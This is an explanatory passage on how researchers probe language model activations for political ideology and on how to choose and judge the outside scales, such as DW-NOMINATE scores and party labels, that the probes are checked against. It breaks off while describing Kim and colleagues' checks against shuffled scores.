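# Testing whether a probe in a language model measures political ideology

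## What a political probe reads and what it might show

A large language model predicts the next piece of a text, computing many thousands of intermediate numbers for each prediction. A probe is a small statistical model that a researcher trains afterwards to predict some property of the text from those numbers alone. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the method to studies from 2015 that used it to look for grammar and word meaning. Researchers have since trained probes to predict political ideology. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, fitted theirs to scores that summarise how US lawmakers vote. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress, labelled by the member's party. In both cases the probe's predictions agreed closely with the labels, but it is less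 clear what that agreement shows about the model.

### Inside the model

Take the sentence "Congress should raise the minimum wage". The model first cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each. In Llama 3.1 8B, the model Tam studied, each list has 4,096 entries. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, 32 in this model. A layer computes something from the current list and adds the result to it, so the list at any depth is the original one plus everything the layers have added so far. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write it as

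h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

where h(ℓ) is the residual stream after layer ℓ. The MLP term comes from a block that works on each token separately. The Attn term comes from the attention heads, small units that move information between tokens. At the start, the numbers at "wage" depend on that word alone. A head can draw information from "raise" and "minimum" and add it to the stream at "wage", and after several layers the numbers there may depend on the whole sentence. For this reason researchers often take their numbers from the last token of a text.

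An activation is the list of numbers at one such place, such as the residual stream at "wage" after layer 18, or the output of a single head. Studies probe different places. Kim and colleagues fitted a separate probe to every attention head, which means 1,024 probes in a model with 32 layers of 32 heads. Tam probed the residual stream, which contains the contributions of all the heads and MLP blocks up to the probed layer. Two papers can therefore both report a political direction after probing entirely different sets of numbers.

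### From activation to reading

A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the products, usually with a constant on top:

reading = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

Suppose the activation at "wage" had only three numbers, (2, 3, 1), and the probe's weights were (0.5, −0.5, 0) with no constant. The reading would be 1 − 1.5 + 0 = −0.5, which is moderately liberal on a scale from −1 (liberal) to 1 (conservative). The arithmetic is the same for an activation with 4,096 numbers. The weights define a direction in the space of all possible activations, and the reading gives a text's position along that direction.

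The three common ways to get the weights can give very different results. The table extends the toy case to four sentences with invented activations. Each sentence's first number depends on both political side and topic, the second depends only on topic, and the third never changes.

| Sentence | Side | Activation | Fitted probe | Difference of averages | Principal direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
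| Congress should raise the minimum wage | left | (2, 3, 1) | −0.5 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Congress should cut the capital gains tax | right | (4, 3, 1) | 0.5 | 8 | 5.0 |
| Congress should ban assault rifles | left | (−4, −3, 1) | −0.5 | −8 | −5.0 |
| Congress should protect gun owners | right | (−2, −3, 1) | 0.5 | −4 | −3.5 |

Fitting a probe means choosing the weights that bring its readings closest to the labels, usually with a penalty on large weights. Fitting uses the label of every text, and the labels can be graded scores. Here the fitted weights subtract the second number from the first, which cancels the topic and leaves the political side.

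The difference of averages needs only two groups of texts. Subtracting the mean activation of the left-wing texts, (−1, 0, 1), from that of the right-wing texts, (1, 0, 1), gives the direction (2, 0, 0). The method cannot cancel the effect of topic, so it places the minimum wage sentence to the right of the one about gun owners. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) points out that the method also cannot use graded labels. A researcher with voting scores would first have to split the scale in two, which loses the difference between a moderate and a hardliner of the same party.

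The principal direction is the line along which the activations vary most, whatever the reason. In the toy case, the weights are about (0.73, 0.69, 0), and the line mostly separates economic sentences from sentences about guns. Finding the line requires no labels, but its sign is arbitrary, so a few labelled examples are needed to tell which end is which. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) does this by majority rule.

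Political scientists have long used principal directions successfully, though on data better suited to the method. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) computes one from the answers of 184 parliamentarians to 67 questions and checks it against the known left-to-right order of the parties. All of those answers are to political questions, so it is unsurprising if the largest variation among them is political. A language model's activations also carry grammar, topic, length and much else. If their principal direction still lines up with an outside scale, that is more striking than the same agreement from a fitted probe, whose weights are chosen to produce it.

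One should still check that the direction was found without labels, because many studies take the principal direction of the differences between paired texts, one from each side, and pairing them this way already uses the labels. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) shows that when the gap between the groups is large compared with the other variation among the pairs, this direction becomes the difference between the groups' averages.

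The toy case's result also appears in real activations. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), which studies how models rank competing instructions, compares a fitted probe, a difference of averages, and a difference of averages corrected for the variation within each group. All three separated the two classes cleanly, but the cosine between the fitted probe and the plain difference of averages was 0.069 on average, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The direction that separates the classes better may also be less repeatable. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) splits the data into halves by topic, derives a direction from each half and compares the two. For English text in one small model, the agreement was 0.858 for differences of averages and 0.516 for fitted weights, with the penalty on large weights held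 at one fixed setting. Any mention of "the ideology direction" therefore needs to specify the method used to find it.

### Scoring the agreement

Where the outside labels are graded, the usual score is the Spearman correlation, written ρ. One ranks the texts or people by the probe's reading, ranks them again by the outside score, and compares the ranks. Without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a person's two ranks and n the number of people. If a probe orders five lawmakers correctly except for one pair of neighbours, Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.9. Identical orders give 1, reversed orders −1. Distances play no part, so a probe that bunches all the moderates together at one end can still score 1 if it keeps them in order.

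With two groups, researchers mostly report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right-wing text gets a higher reading than a randomly chosen left-wing one. Guessing gives 0.5. In the table, the difference of averages orders three of the four left–right pairs correctly (AUC 0.75), and the fitted probe orders all four correctly (AUC 1). Tam found a similar gap at layer 18, where the AUC was 0.715 for the difference of averages and 0.945 for the fitted probe. Tam takes the gap as a sign that the model represents partisanship in more than one dimension. That may be true, but the gap is weak evidence for it, because the fitted probe is also a single direction and variation in topic alone can produce the same pattern.

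An AUC also differs from a percentage of correct answers because it measures only how well scores are ordered. When Tam asked the model directly to name the party behind each tweet, it was right 64.4% of the time. That task requires choosing a party for every tweet, including season's greetings, so the gap between 64.4% and an AUC of 0.945 does not show that the model has 30 points of knowledge missing from its answers.

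Both scores mean little on the texts the probe was fitted to, because a probe with 4,096 weights can match almost any set of labels on a few dozen texts. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) fitted classifiers to 48 prompts, half of them politically sensitive, scored them on the same 48, and states that this demonstrates only that those prompts are separable. Held-out testing means fitting on one part of the data and scoring on the rest. Cross-validation repeats this until every part has been used as the test set. Tam's AUC at layer 18 falls only from 0.945 to 0.935 under cross-validation, so overfitting is a minor worry with that many tweets. The choice of what to hold out matters as much as holding something out. A random split of tweets leaves the same politicians on both sides, so a probe can raise its score by recognising an individual's habits. Holding out whole politicians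 or whole topics is a harder test.

### Three claims that need different evidence

"The model has a linear representation of ideology" can mean at least three things.

The most modest interpretation is that ideology can be decoded from the activations. A good held-out score supports this if it beats what one could predict from surface features of the text. *How Language Models Choose Sides* points out that a model that produces two different outcomes must encode the difference somewhere, so a high-scoring direction should be expected. The paper therefore compares its best probe, which scores 0.97, with a classifier that uses only surface features, and credits the activations with the 17-point difference. A high score is even more expected for politics, because the activations are computed from the words, and the words of a partisan tweet usually reveal the party.

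A stronger claim is that the direction represents ideology itself, not something correlated with it. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives the example of a map of Toronto, which carries information about both the city's streets and the ink the printer had in stock, but does not represent the ink. Similarly, a direction that sorts lawmakers by ideology also carries information about their party, their region, the issues they discuss and the phrases their press offices prefer. High agreement with voting scores does not show which of these the direction represents, because they are correlated in Congress. The evidence has to come from cases where they differ, such as members of one party with different voting records, or sentences that take opposing positions on one topic in nearly the same words. Tam acknowledges this problem by defining the direction as whatever separates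 the tweets of the two parties' members.

A further claim is that the model uses the direction when it writes. Philosophers tend to include this use in the meaning of "represents". Yetman requires that the information play a causal role in the system's behaviour, and one of the three criteria in Harding's (2023) *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* is that the rest of the network uses the information. Treating this claim separately is still convenient because it needs different experiments. Testing it requires changing the activations, by adding a multiple of the direction (steering) or removing the direction (ablation), and observing the output.

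A probe's score is a poor guide to what happens when researchers change the activations it reads. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, found a difference-of-averages direction that separated questions about invented places and things from questions about real ones with an AUC of 1.000. They hoped that pushing the activations along this direction would make the model decline to answer, but it made the model fabricate more answers. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, broke the activations behind a truthfulness probe into small components and removed some of them. Removing components that weighed heavily in the probe, but to which the model's answer was not especially sensitive, flipped the answer in about 6% of cases. Removing components important to both flipped it in 13 to 27%, depending on how many were removed,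 and removing random ones flipped it in 1%. Averaged over five resamples of the data, components important to both still had a larger effect than those important mainly to the probe, but the gap was smaller (10.5% against 5.9%). A model can also use information that a probe fails to decode. In image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports middle-layer activations that influence the answer although a probe can barely read the count from them.

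Successful steering leaves open whether the direction represents political ideology. Tam argues that the effects of steering show the direction to be a genuine feature of the model's computation. That may be right, but the feature could be how much a text sounds like a Republican press release, and increasing that would also change the output.

### Whose politics the reading describes

An outside measure of political leaning can describe either the model or the people whose words it is processing or imitating. Kim and colleagues asked models for statements in the name of particular lawmakers, and the voting scores describe those lawmakers. Tam's party labels describe the people who wrote the tweets. If the probe's readings agree with such labels, the model can distinguish left from right in other people, as someone who follows American politics can do regardless of their own views.

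Other studies measure the political leaning of the models themselves from their answers, without using a probe. *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025) scores each answer −1 if it leans left and 1 if it leans right, then averages the scores. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) has models vote on real parliamentary motions and places them on the same map as the parties, where they cluster in the centre-left. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gave five models the Political Compass questionnaire in English, Spanish and French. All five landed on the economic left in every language, though their exact positions varied between languages.

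Researchers can mistake the view a passage describes for the model's own view when they train a probe on politicians and then apply it to text the model writes. Kim and colleagues applied such a probe to essays on immigration and abortion, and the readings turned liberal at a phrase reporting what supporters of immigration argue. That reading fits the phrase, but the essay went on to report the opposing case. The probe had picked up the view under discussion, which the model need not share.

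In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) applied the probe from the tweet study to 84 prompts on topics ranging from abortion to cooking a steak. The average reading was 0.169, on the Republican side of zero, whereas Republican tweets had averaged only 0.080. Yet the text that the model went on to write was balanced throughout. Zero on this scale is the dividing line between the two parties' tweets, so there is little reason to expect neutral prompts that are not tweets, such as an unfinished sentence about steak, to fall there.

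## Choosing an outside measure of political leaning

The labels used to fit a probe determine its scale. Tam's probe was fitted to party labels, and one fitted to voting scores would have a different zero and different endpoints. The choice of outside measure therefore largely determines what a high correlation can mean.

The choice is hard partly because political scientists do not agree on what ideology is. O'Hagan and Schein (2024), in *Measurement in the Age of LLMs*, note that one scholar catalogued hundreds of definitions, and that quantitative researchers have usually responded by treating ideology as a position on a scale that predicts some behaviour, such as voting. Adcock and Collier (2001), in *Measurement Validity*, distinguish the background concept (everything people mean by "ideology"), the systematized concept (the definition one researcher adopts), the indicator (the procedure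 that produces numbers) and the scores. A measure is valid when its scores capture the systematized concept. A researcher might define ideology as a position on a liberal–conservative line that guides a lawmaker's decisions, use recorded votes as the indicator, and arrive at a score of −0.4 for a particular senator. A critic could object to the definition or, separately, to the use of votes. Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought this approach to computer science, arguing that many harms of automated systems come from a mismatch between something nobody can observe directly, such as a teacher's effectiveness, and the data used to measure it.

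### From votes to a score

Kim and colleagues fitted their probes to DW-NOMINATE, the most widely used scale of American legislators. It is calculated from yea and nay votes in Congress since 1789, leaving out votes where the losing side was tiny. Its inventors, Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal, explain the idea with road maps in a draft chapter (McCarty, Poole and Rosenthal 2009, in *X-Politics*). If two senators both vote on 500 bills and take opposite sides on 200, their disagreement score is 0.40. With such a score for every pair of senators, one can draw a map of the Senate, much as one could reconstruct a map of the United States from a table of driving distances.

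NOMINATE itself reaches the map by modelling each vote. Everson, Valelly and colleagues (2016), in *NOMINATE and American Political Development*, give an accessible account. Every legislator has an ideal point, the policy he or she likes best, and every vote has two locations, one for the outcome if the yeas win and one if the nays do. A legislator usually votes for the nearer outcome, but not always. On a single dimension,

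P(yea) = Φ(β·exp(−½w²d_y²) − β·exp(−½w²d_n²))

where d_y and d_n are the distances from the ideal point to the yea and nay outcomes, and β and w are constants for the whole legislature. Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the difference into a probability. Equal distances give 0.5.

Their example is a legislature with three members and two votes. A votes yea both times, B votes yea and then nay, and C votes nay both times. They set β to 5 and w to 1, put the outcomes of the first vote at 0.3 (yea) and 0.7 (nay), and put those of the second at −0.3 and −0.1. Applying the formula to three possible ideal points gives the probability of each member's actual pair of votes:

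| Ideal point | A: yea, yea | B: yea, nay | C: nay, nay |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.58 |

A legislator at 0, for instance, votes yea on the first bill with probability 0.81 and nay on the second with probability 0.58, so the probability of casting both votes is their product, 0.47. Each member gets the position that makes their actual votes most probable. Among these three positions, that is −1 for A, 0 for B and 1 for C.

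In a real Congress, the locations of the outcomes are also unknown, so the algorithm starts from a guess. It adjusts the vote locations while holding the legislators fixed, then the legislators while holding the votes fixed, then the constants, and repeats these steps until the estimates stop changing much. The DW ("dynamic, weighted") version also requires each legislator's position to stay fixed or move in a straight line over a whole career, so that scores from different Congresses share one scale. It keeps all scores between −1 and 1.

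This procedure does not use the content of the bills. Researchers add the labels "liberal" and "conservative" afterwards, based on where each legislator ended up. The Bulwark's *The Mismeasure of Ideology* points out that a bill to abolish the income tax and a bill to cut it by one per cent would therefore affect the scores identically if the same people voted for and against each.

One dimension is still enough to describe most voting. Everson and colleagues report that it correctly classifies about 83% of all individual votes in the history of Congress, and that adding a second dimension raises this only to about 85%. The second dimension mattered most in periods of conflict over race. Between 1937 and 1970, a southern Democrat could be liberal on economic policy and vote against civil rights, but the first-dimension score reflects only the economic liberalism. McCarty and colleagues report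 that one dimension accounted for about 93% of votes by the Congress that began in 2007.

### Belief or party discipline

That 93% can be read in two ways, and Everson and colleagues set out both without choosing between them. The first is that politicians vote differently because they disagree about what government is for. The second is that parties use votes to sharpen their differences and win office, so a member's score partly records how far he or she goes along with the party.

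Poole and Rosenthal (1984) found in *The Polarization of American Politics* that, between 1959 and 1980, two senators from the same state and party had very similar positions, while senators from the same state but different parties were far apart. Since the voters were the same, something about party made the difference. It could have been party discipline, or each party could have been choosing candidates who already shared its beliefs. Party has since become even more important. Caughey et al. (2018) describe roll-call records as overwhelmingly determined by party affiliation rather than by the member's district.

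McCarty (2016), in *In Defense of DW-NOMINATE*, accepts many criticisms of the scores but thinks critics overstate the practical importance of these problems, since careful use can deal with almost all of them. He shows that the scores explain a significant part of the split among Republicans over a set of measures proposed by a Republican administration. This is good evidence that the scores contain more than a party label, but weaker evidence that the extra part is belief, because a member's general willingness to follow the leadership could also predict who defects. McCarty's own claim is fairly modest, as he calls what the scores capture "ideo-lite" and contrasts it with the ideologies of the theory seminar.

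The algorithm sometimes rates members as too moderate because they voted against their own party. The clearest case is the Squad, six outspoken progressives in the House. In the Congress of 2021–2022, a standard model closely related to NOMINATE ranked them between the 56th and the 187th most liberal members, which made them look like moderate Democrats. *Accounting for Protest Voting in the U.S. Congress* (Fowler and Lewis, 2026) attributes this to the Squad sometimes opposing their party's bills for not going far enough, which the model treated as evidence that they were more conservative. Fowler and Lewis gave each majority-party member their own probability of casting a protest vote when at least 90% of the party voted yea. With this change, the Squad filled six of the seven most liberal places.

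Fewer than 1 in 500 votes are protest votes, and correcting for them hardly changes the scores in most Congresses. The exceptions include the three Congresses from 2017 to 2022, in which standard methods did much worse than usual. Kim and colleagues took their labels from the second of these. Protest votes also distort NOMINATE scores, though less than those from the standard model, because NOMINATE's formula allows a member far from both outcomes to be nearly indifferent between them. DW-NOMINATE also places Bernie Sanders closer to the centre than his reputation would suggest, because he occasionally votes against the Democrats. A probe that placed him at the far left would therefore match DW-NOMINATE less well.

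### Other legislatures, parties and news outlets

Researchers have also applied NOMINATE to other parliaments. Simon Hix, Abdul Noury and Gérard Roland used it to score members of the European Parliament from their votes. Nourji (2026) uses these scores in *Political Ideology in Large Language Models* to probe models for European ideology, and explains that the first dimension separates left from right and the second separates supporters from opponents of European integration. The scores for the 1999–2004 parliament cover 695 members from 15 countries. Because the procedure is so close to the American one, a researcher can run the same probing experiment on both legislatures. However, a score of 0.3 in the European Parliament need not mean the same politics as 0.3 in the US Congress, because the scores come from votes on different bills by different members.

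Roll-call scaling works poorly in some countries. Kato, Purnomo and colleagues (2024) point out in *L(u)PIN* that Japan records individual votes for only a limited number of bills. They add that positions on different issues do not group together in Japan as they do in the United States, where an opponent of gun control probably also opposes abortion. A politician's view on the constitutional status of Japan's armed forces may reveal little about their other views, so a single left–right line could be a poor summary even with complete voting records.

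Party label is the easiest alternative to use. It is available for almost every politician, requires no statistical model, and reflects a public choice the politician made. But it is the same for the most cautious and the most radical member of a party.

The Manifesto Project scores parties from their election manifestos. Trained coders split each manifesto into short statements and assign each one to a category, such as support for welfare spending or for a stronger military. The project's standard left–right score is the percentage of statements in a fixed set of right-wing categories minus the percentage in a fixed set of left-wing ones. The score therefore depends partly on how much space a party gives to left–right questions. A manifesto with 30% right-wing statements, 20% left-wing and 50% neither scores +10. If the party doubles the manifesto's length by adding statements that belong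 to neither set, the score falls to +5, even though none of the party's positions have changed.

Expert surveys rely on the judgment of people who study the parties instead of on documents. The best known in Europe is the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which political scientists place each party between extreme left and extreme right. In *Affective Polarization Amongst Swedish Politicians*, t'Serstevens, Cerina and Peper (2025) used it alongside a roll-call scale they computed from ten years of Swedish votes. The latest survey available to them dated from 2019 and gave only one score per party. The roll-call scale gave individual scores, but 17 of the 78 politicians in their sample had not sat in parliament during those years.

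Researchers often use ratings of news outlets from two American companies, Ad Fontes Media and AllSides. Ad Fontes Media asks small panels of analysts, balanced between left, centre and right, to score individual articles, then averages the scores to rate the outlet. AllSides sorts outlets into five groups from left to right, using editorial panels and surveys in which readers judge articles without seeing where they appeared. Both companies define the centre by current American politics. A researcher who gives every article its outlet's rating will also assign a political leaning to articles with no political content, such as football results.

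Wu, Nagler and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Used to Estimate the Latent Positions*, distinguish scales based on a politician's behaviour from scales based on how others perceive the politician. Behaviour is harder to dispute, but it depends on the choices available, since legislators can vote only on bills that reach the floor. Perceptions can take into account what a politician says or leaves unsaid, but they can also reflect reputation and fashion.

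| Scale | Raw material | Behaviour or judgement | Who gets a score | Differences within a party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DW-NOMINATE | Votes in the US Congress | Behaviour | Each legislator | Yes |
| Hix–Noury–Roland | Votes in the European Parliament | Behaviour | Each member | Yes |
| Party label | Public affiliation | Behaviour | Each politician | No |
| Manifesto Project | Manifestos sorted by coders | Both | Each party at each election | No |
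| Chapel Hill | Ratings by political scientists | Judgement | Each party | No |
| Ad Fontes, AllSides | Ratings by panels and readers | Judgement | Each outlet | Does not apply |

Researchers can choose among outside measures by asking whether each one measures the concept they want to make a claim about, how much random error it contains, whether it varies within parties, and how independent it is of the model's training data.

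### Matching the scale to the claim

Party labels can support only a claim about partisanship. DW-NOMINATE scores come closer to ideology, but they measure a legislator's general voting position and are a poor guide to any one issue. Wu and colleagues had ChatGPT compare senators in pairs and built separate scales from its answers, including one for gun control. Sanders ranked as the most liberal senator overall but in the middle of the Democrats on gun control. If a probe for "ideology" ranked him as a moderate when the model processed a passage about guns, that result would be reasonable, but it would be counted as an error if the probe were tested against a general left–right score.

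A DW-NOMINATE score summarises a member's whole career and allows only steady movement in one direction, so it may not match a prompt that asks for a statement from a single year, such as 2019. Caughey and Schickler (2016), in *Substance and Change in Congressional Ideology*, argue that this assumption works poorly when members' positions change rapidly or reverse. They found that a more flexible model better fitted the southern Democrats of the New Deal era. The problem is probably smaller for recent members with short careers.

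Researchers can also check a scale against data that was not used to build it. Fowler and Lewis compared their corrected scores with a scale built from campaign donations, which places politicians near the people who give them money. Within the majority party, the corrected scores agreed with the donation scale better than the standard scores did in 20 of 21 Congresses. This does not prove the corrected scores right, because donors can misjudge politicians or give to gain access. But such a consistent improvement is still some evidence for them, since donations and protest votes have little obvious reason to produce the same errors.

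### Reliability and the ceiling it sets

Reliability is the share of the variation in a measure that is not random error. A scale with a reliability of 0.8 would give somewhat different scores if the measurement were repeated with new votes or new raters. More data reduces the random error. As Everson and colleagues explain, a hundred observations leave about three times as much uncertainty as a thousand, so a legislator who served briefly has a less certain score than a veteran.

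Random error weakens any correlation, and the standard formula for the loss is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of probe × reliability of scale)

Suppose the probe's readings have a reliability of 0.80, the outside scale has a reliability of 0.90, and the two underlying quantities correlate at 0.90. The square root of the product of the reliabilities is about 0.85, and multiplying it by 0.90 gives an expected observed correlation of about 0.76. Even if the underlying quantities were identical, the observed correlation would average about 0.85. The formula is exact for Pearson correlations and a reasonable guide for Spearman's.

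The highest correlation a probe can reach with the scale is lower within a party than across the legislature. Suppose a scale's scores have a standard deviation of 0.45 across the legislature and 0.15 within each party, with random error of 0.10 throughout. The scale's reliability is then 1 − 0.10²/0.45², or 0.95, for the legislature, but only 1 − 0.10²/0.15², or 0.56, within a party. A flawless probe would reach a correlation of 0.97 overall and 0.75 within a party. Error in the scale can therefore explain part of a drop in the correlation within parties. The size of this effect for a real scale depends on that scale's errors. Voteview's *DW-NOMINATE Scores With Bootstrapped Standard Errors* makes it possible to estimate them.

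Researchers sometimes use the formula in reverse, dividing an observed correlation by the square root to estimate the true one. This is risky because it assumes that the errors in the two measures are random and unrelated, and the errors caused by party discipline are not random. If party discipline pushes voting scores towards the party average, and the model's representation of a politician also relies on party, the shared distortion raises the observed correlation and the correction inflates it further.

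An outside measure can also be so weak that agreement with it means almost nothing. In *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared AI agents with their owners. They tried three measures of each owner's politics, all computed from up to ten of the owner's tweets. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the tweets from −1 (left) to 1 (right). A second measure counted partisan phrases, and a third counted mentions of politicians and news outlets associated with each side. Gemini's ratings correlated with the phrase counts at 0.129 and with the name counts at 0.089. The two counts correlated with each other at 0.314.

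The attenuation formula shows how poor this is. If the word lists measured the same thing equally well, each would have a reliability of 0.314, and a perfect measure of that thing would correlate with each at √0.314, or 0.56. Gemini's ratings fell far below that. Either they were very noisy for these people, or they measured something else. (The three comparisons cover different sets of users, from 356 to 1,096 people, so the calculation is only rough.)

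The phrase lists suggest some reasons. The account owners tweeted mostly about AI, programming and cryptocurrency. "Equity" counts as a left-wing phrase, though someone in finance may mean shares, and any mention of Elon Musk counts as right-wing, even in a complaint about him. Most of the tweets had no political content, and Gemini had instructions to score those near zero.

Luo and colleagues put more weight on a comparison of groups. People whom the phrase list classed as left-wing averaged −0.047 on Gemini's scale, and those it classed as right-wing averaged +0.041. Both methods gave nonzero scores to 226 people and placed 65.5% of them on the same side, where guessing would give about half. The two measures therefore overlap somewhat, but a researcher who used one of them to validate a probe could not tell whether a poor result came from the probe or from the measure. Statistical significance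 would not help, because with a thousand people even a correlation of 0.1 is significant.

### Variation within parties

Party labels, manifestos and the Chapel Hill survey give one value per party, so they cannot test how a probe ranks members of the same party.

Using individual scores only partly solves this problem, because most of the variation may still be between the parties. In the Senate that Wu and colleagues studied, Democrats' and Republicans' DW-NOMINATE scores did not overlap. With two parties of equal size and no overlap, a predictor that outputs only the party gets a Spearman correlation of about 0.87. One that separates the parties perfectly but orders the members of each at random gets about 0.75. A probe can therefore achieve a high overall correlation using only party membership, so the within-party correlation must also be reported.

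Ideology is easier to separate from party in European parliaments, where members spread across several groups and many national parties. The Congresses of the 1960s, which had liberal Republicans and conservative southern Democrats, would also separate the two better than recent Congresses do, though training data probably contains less about their ordinary members.

### What the model has already read

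DW-NOMINATE scores are free to download, and journalists have quoted them for decades, so they are probably in the training data of most large models, along with a lot of commentary on which politicians are moderates. A model could represent a senator as conservative because it has learned a published score, a columnist's description, or many reports of speeches and votes. Only the last of these would suggest that the model organises politicians by ideology itself, but the probe's results would agree with DW-NOMINATE in all three cases.

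Wu and colleagues tested how much ChatGPT can infer about senators' ideology from only their names, parties and states. They asked it which of two senators was more conservative, for all 5,151 pairs. The resulting scale correlated with DW-NOMINATE at 0.967 across the Senate, 0.838 among Democrats and 0.649 among Republicans. They argue that ChatGPT was not simply repeating the published scores, and the differences between the two rankings support this. Mitch McConnell was the 38th most conservative senator by voting record and the 2nd according to ChatGPT, while Lindsey Graham was 45th and 11th. ChatGPT's scale was also better than DW-NOMINATE at predicting how political activists perceive the senators.

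This makes copying unlikely to be the whole explanation, but it does not make the two scales independent. After Wu and colleagues accounted for activists' perceptions and campaign donations, ChatGPT's answers still correlated with DW-NOMINATE at 0.441. ChatGPT had learned something specific to voting, whether from the votes, news reports about them or the scores. The close match with activists has a similar explanation, since language models are trained on much of the same commentary that activists read. A probe may therefore agree better with scales based on judgement than with scales based on votes without being any better at detecting ideology.

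New events are a better safeguard against memorisation than a newer release of the same scale. According to Voteview, adding a Congress changes recent members' scores only slightly, so a model that had memorised the old scores would do nearly as well on the new ones. Wu and colleagues showed that their gun control scale predicted senators' votes on a 2022 gun safety law, passed after ChatGPT's training data ended. For some of their tests, O'Hagan and Schein wrote fictional characters and situations, which no model could have seen. But invented people have no voting record, so the results have to be compared with the researcher's own judgement.

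Fowler and Lewis's corrected scores are another option, at least for models trained before 2026. If a probe on such a model places the Squad at the far left, that placement matches the corrected scores rather than the standard ones, so it cannot come from a memorised table of standard scores. It could still come from the members' reputation, since newspapers regularly describe them as the left wing of their party.

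A rating by another language model is the least independent measure of a politician's leaning. Such ratings are cheap and cover everyone, which is why t'Serstevens and colleagues asked GPT-4o to place Swedish politicians. They also hoped the ratings would reflect public opinion as well as votes. That may be an advantage in their study of hostility on Twitter, but it is a serious flaw when judging a probe, because two models trained on overlapping text can share the same mistaken impression of a politician, and their agreement would then look like accuracy.

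## Fitting the probe and checking it against scrambled labels

In their study of lawmakers, Kim and colleagues fitted a probe to an outside measure, the DW-NOMINATE scores of everyone associated with the 116th Congress, which sat from 2019 to 2021. These 552 people were 449 House members (including non-voting delegates and members who took over a seat mid-term), 102 senators and the president. The researchers chose this Congress because the training data of Llama 2, one of their models, runs to September 2022 and so covers the whole period.

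### From a name to a prediction

Each lawmaker gets one prompt. It contains a request for a statement by the named person, "a politician in the United States", followed by the start of the answer: in 2019, this person said that. Only the name changes between prompts. The prompt contains no votes, speeches or party label, so any information about a lawmaker's politics that a probe picks up has to come from what the model associates with the name.

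Kim and colleagues ran the prompts through three open chat models (Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7b-instruct and Vicuna-7b, a further-trained version of Llama 2) and recorded the output of every attention head, which is a list of 128 numbers. This produced 1,024 tables for each model, one per head, each with 552 rows and 128 columns. They fitted a separate probe to each table.

The probes use ridge regression, which chooses the weights θ that minimise

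Σᵢ (yᵢ − θ·xᵢ)² + λ‖θ‖²

where yᵢ is the DW-NOMINATE score of lawmaker i, xᵢ is the head's activation for that lawmaker, and θ·xᵢ is the probe's reading. The first term adds up the squared errors. The second is the sum of the squared weights, multiplied by a constant λ that sets how much large weights count against the fit. With λ at zero, this is ordinary least squares.

The penalty matters because 128 weights are a lot for a few hundred lawmakers. Fitting that many weights to 276 random scores by ordinary least squares would, on average, reproduce 128/276, or 46%, of the variation in those scores, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.68. The penalty shrinks the weights, most strongly along directions in which the activations hardly vary, where chance has the most influence on the fit. Kim and colleagues tried seven values of λ from 0 to 1,000 and chose 1. The exact value made little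 difference. For the best head in Llama 2, the held-out correlation was 0.818 with no penalty, 0.854 at λ = 1 and 0.843 at λ = 1,000.

The held-out correlations come from two-fold cross-validation. Kim and colleagues randomly split the lawmakers into two halves of 276, fitted a probe on each half, computed its Spearman correlation on the other half, and averaged the two correlations. Each lawmaker has only one prompt, so nobody appears in both halves.

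The table gives the results, including those for the altered scores discussed below. Every row except the 32-head average reports the best of the 1,024 heads.

| Spearman correlation | Llama 2 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.854 | 0.846 | 0.861 |
| Nonlinear probe | 0.855 | 0.838 | 0.872 |
| Average of 32 heads | 0.870 | 0.864 | 0.885 |
| Shuffled scores | 0.152 | 0.140 | 0.156 |
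| Sine of the scores | 0.551 | 0.534 | 0.558 |
| Cubed scores | 0.842 | 0.841 | 0.860 |

The best head is not much better than the next best ones. Many heads in the middle layers reach about 0.8, and the tenth-best head in Llama 2 reaches 0.837. Vicuna's best head is in layer 24, but a head in layer 17 scores only 0.002 lower, so the ranking is weak evidence of which layer matters most.

Averaging the predictions of several heads helps a little because their errors partly cancel. In Llama 2, nearly all of the gain comes from the first eight heads. The average of 512 heads, half of the model's total, still scores 0.848, so the information the probes use is available in a large part of the network. This is partly to be expected, since all the heads in a layer read from the same residual stream.

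The nonlinear probes have a hidden layer, which lets them fit curves and combinations of activation values that a weighted sum would miss. They did slightly better than the linear probes in two models and slightly worse in the third. Kim and colleagues count this as support for a linear representation, which they define as one that linear probes predict accurately and more flexible probes do not predict better. The result shows that a researcher loses little accuracy by using a weighted sum. It is weaker evidence that the model's own encoding is linear, because 276 lawmakers may be too few for a flexible probe to learn a curve even if one exists.

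### Shuffled, cubed and wavy scores

With over a thousand heads to choose from, researchers might find one to predict almost any set of numbers. Kim and colleagues tested this by altering the scores in three ways and refitting the probes.

Shuffling gives each lawmaker the score of another lawmaker at random. The best correlation then falls to about 0.15.

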